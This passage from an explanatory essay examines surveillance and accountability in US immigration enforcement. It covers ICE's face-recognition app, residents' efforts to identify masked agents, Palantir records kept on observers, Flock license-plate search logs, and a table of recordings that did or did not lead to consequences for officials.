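Being watched can also make officers avoid work that the public needs. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) found that crime usually fell slightly after government investigations of American police departments, but homicides rose sharply in five cities where the investigation followed a killing that had gone viral. They attribute the rise mainly to officers making far fewer stops and other contacts with the public. The cause is uncertain because the five cities differed from the others in more than the publicity. However, Prat's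 model predicts something similar when people judge an agent's actions instead of the results.

### Masked agents and face recognition

In 2025 the immigration agency ICE gave its agents a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares photographs of faces with government pictures. People could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens, according to a Homeland Security document obtained by the news site 404 Media. Illinois and Chicago sued to stop the app in January 2026, saying agents had used it more than 100,000 times. In Oregon, it returned two different names for the same woman. ICE also plans to extend its face recognition to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

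Many agents wore masks, so residents tried to identify them. Volunteers for the website ICE List used AI to guess what the covered part of a face looked like, then searched online for matching pictures. The site's founder, Dominick Skinner, acknowledged that the searches often produced the wrong person and said volunteers checked names before publishing them.

The two sides had similar tools but could do very different things with a match:

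| | ICE agent | Resident |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A face or license plate | Usually a partly covered face |
| Records to search | Government photographs, vehicle registrations, case files | Public pictures, social media, a leaked list of staff |
| Who checks the match | The agent | Volunteers, or nobody |
| What a match allows | Detaining someone or starting a file on her | Publishing a name, complaining or suing |

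Residents who did not check carefully also harmed innocent people. In January 2026 an agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, who had been monitoring ICE. People asked an AI chatbot to remove the agent's mask from a picture, and it generated a fictitious face. Some then wrongly accused Steve Grove, publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, of the shooting. Reporters identified the agent as Jonathan Ross through court records of an earlier incident that officials had mentioned.

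Technology companies could also decide what residents could see, while ICE's access to its own databases did not depend on an app store's rules. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting the locations of ICE agents, after the attorney general demanded it. Apple also removed an app that stored videos of agents but did not show their current locations. Meta later blocked links to ICE List.

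States and cities passed laws to make agents identifiable. California banned most officers from wearing masks, but in February 2026 a federal judge blocked the ban because it treated federal agents differently from state police. Another judge paused a Philadelphia law requiring federal agents to unmask and show badges because it probably interfered with federal operations, according to Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law*.

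Officials defended agents' masks as protection. Prosecutors charged three women with following an ICE agent home from work in Los Angeles and livestreaming the journey. Officials also said that a gunman who killed two detainees at an ICE office in Dallas in September 2025 had used apps that track agents. Homeland Security claimed that assaults on its officers had risen more than 1,000 percent. Colorado Public Radio found in federal court records that charges for such assaults had risen about 25 percent, though not every assault leads to a charge. A visible badge number would let someone file a complaint without learning where an agent lives.

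### Records on the people filming

During an ICE operation in Maine in January 2026, Polyxenia Pantos filmed an arrest near a car registered to her spouse, Carlyn Williams. An agent entered details of both women into Investigative Case Management, a system Palantir built for ICE, according to *האח הגדול של טראמפ*, a report on the court papers by the Israeli news site ynet. A border officer then ran face searches on the agent's photographs. Engadget's *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* reports that the agent called Williams and suggested she tell Pantos not to do it again, because people who did might end up on a domestic terrorism watch list.

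ICE's records can also reach border officers, as Kimery (2026) explains in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. The observers' lawyers say the agent's record on Williams led border officers to detain both women. *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) describes other agents leading observers back to the observers' homes. When one team reported doing this, the command center replied, "Take em home." Williams and Pantos have stopped observing.

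Homeland Security calls the case meritless and denies that it put any of the observers on a terrorism watch list. It says the agent made records of people he considered a safety threat. The government told the judge in an early hearing that the agents were acting on their own, but an official witness later testified that agents who lead observers home are acting within the scope of their job. The lawyers learned this because the judge let them question officials and obtain documents, though on only two of the 24 teams in Maine.

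Todd Lyons, then ICE's director, told Congress in February 2026 that there was "no database for protesters." USA Today's *ICE secretly tracked protesters* (2026) describes an "Agitator Log" that the newspaper obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its 60 entries from the Minneapolis area include details such as cars and license plates. Some officers described dangerous driving, but one entry concerns a woman who filmed and made hand gestures. Michael Khalili recognized his own encounters from the dates and his black Hyundai. The government had revoked his membership in a program for faster airport screening the day after one encounter, though the log does not prove that the two are connected.

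Another group of Minnesota observers sued over the agents' conduct and won an early order against it, which an appeals court reversed. After the operation ended, the judge dismissed the suit because the observers no longer faced immediate harm, and refused to make the government hand over its records. FOX 9's *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed* reports that the observers had submitted more than a hundred sworn statements. CBS News' *Lawsuit alleging ICE agents violated protesters' constitutional rights during Operation Metro Surge* adds that they had asked the court to have their records erased.

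Filming can also expose the people observers want to help. A video of an arrest may show an immigrant's face, her children or the neighbors, and the government can search public videos too. An observer can blur those faces before posting the video and give the original to a lawyer.

### Logs of license-plate searches

Database logs can reveal police searches that bystanders have no way to film. Flock Safety's license-plate system records which police department ran each search and the reason the officer entered. In May 2025, 404 Media used these logs from Danville, Illinois, to show that local police around the country had run searches for immigration enforcement. Illinois law restricts sharing plate data for that purpose. A state audit then found that Flock had let federal border officers search data from Illinois cameras. The company paused its trials with federal agencies, and the city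 of Evanston decided to end its contract.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined more than 12 million searches and found that dozens of police departments had looked for vehicles in connection with protests. But the logs contain the reasons officers chose to enter, which can be false. A Kansas police chief searched for his former girlfriend's car 164 times and gave false reasons, such as a missing child. If a department releases logs without removing the plate numbers, it can also expose the drivers police were looking for.

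Two cities in Washington State came close to becoming Brin's second city. A man asked Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley for the pictures their Flock cameras had taken, and in November 2025 a judge ruled that these were public records. The cities had already turned the cameras off. Their officials preferred to do without cameras rather than share them, whereas Brin expected that sharing would make officials behave better. Turning the cameras off protected drivers from surveillance by both the police and their neighbors, but the police lost a tool for finding stolen cars.

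### From recording to consequence

| Recording | Who held it | Who acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney King, 1991 | A bystander | State, then federal prosecutors | No convictions in state court, then two in federal court in 1993 |
| Erik Crespo's interrogation, 2005 | The suspect | His lawyers and prosecutors | A better plea offer, and a perjury charge against the detective |
| Laquan McDonald, 2014 | The city | A judge, then prosecutors | A murder conviction in 2018 |
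| George Floyd, 2020 | A bystander | State prosecutors | A murder conviction in 2021 |
| Immigration agents in Chicago, 2025 | Agents and residents | A federal judge | Limits on force, which an appeals court suspended |
| Illinois plate searches, 2025 | Police departments | State officials and a city | The end of a contract |

In these cases, someone outside the official's chain of command got the recording and had the power to act on it. It also helped when the recording disproved an official account. Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect whom Schneier describes, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, and the recording let prosecutors charge him with perjury. In Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis compared agents' reports with video and found the reports often unreliable. One agent had asked ChatGPT to write his report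 from a short description and some pictures.

Identifying an official was not enough to hold them accountable. The public soon knew who had shot Renee Good, but in January 2026 federal investigators cut off state investigators' access to the evidence. The Indonesian road builders also feared auditors more than village meetings.

The table leaves out the far more common videos that nobody with power ever watched. To find out how much filming helps, a researcher could go through all the complaints against a police force in one year and compare how often similar ones succeeded with and without a bystander's video. This comparison would still miss people who, like Williams and Pantos, stopped filming because they were afraid.
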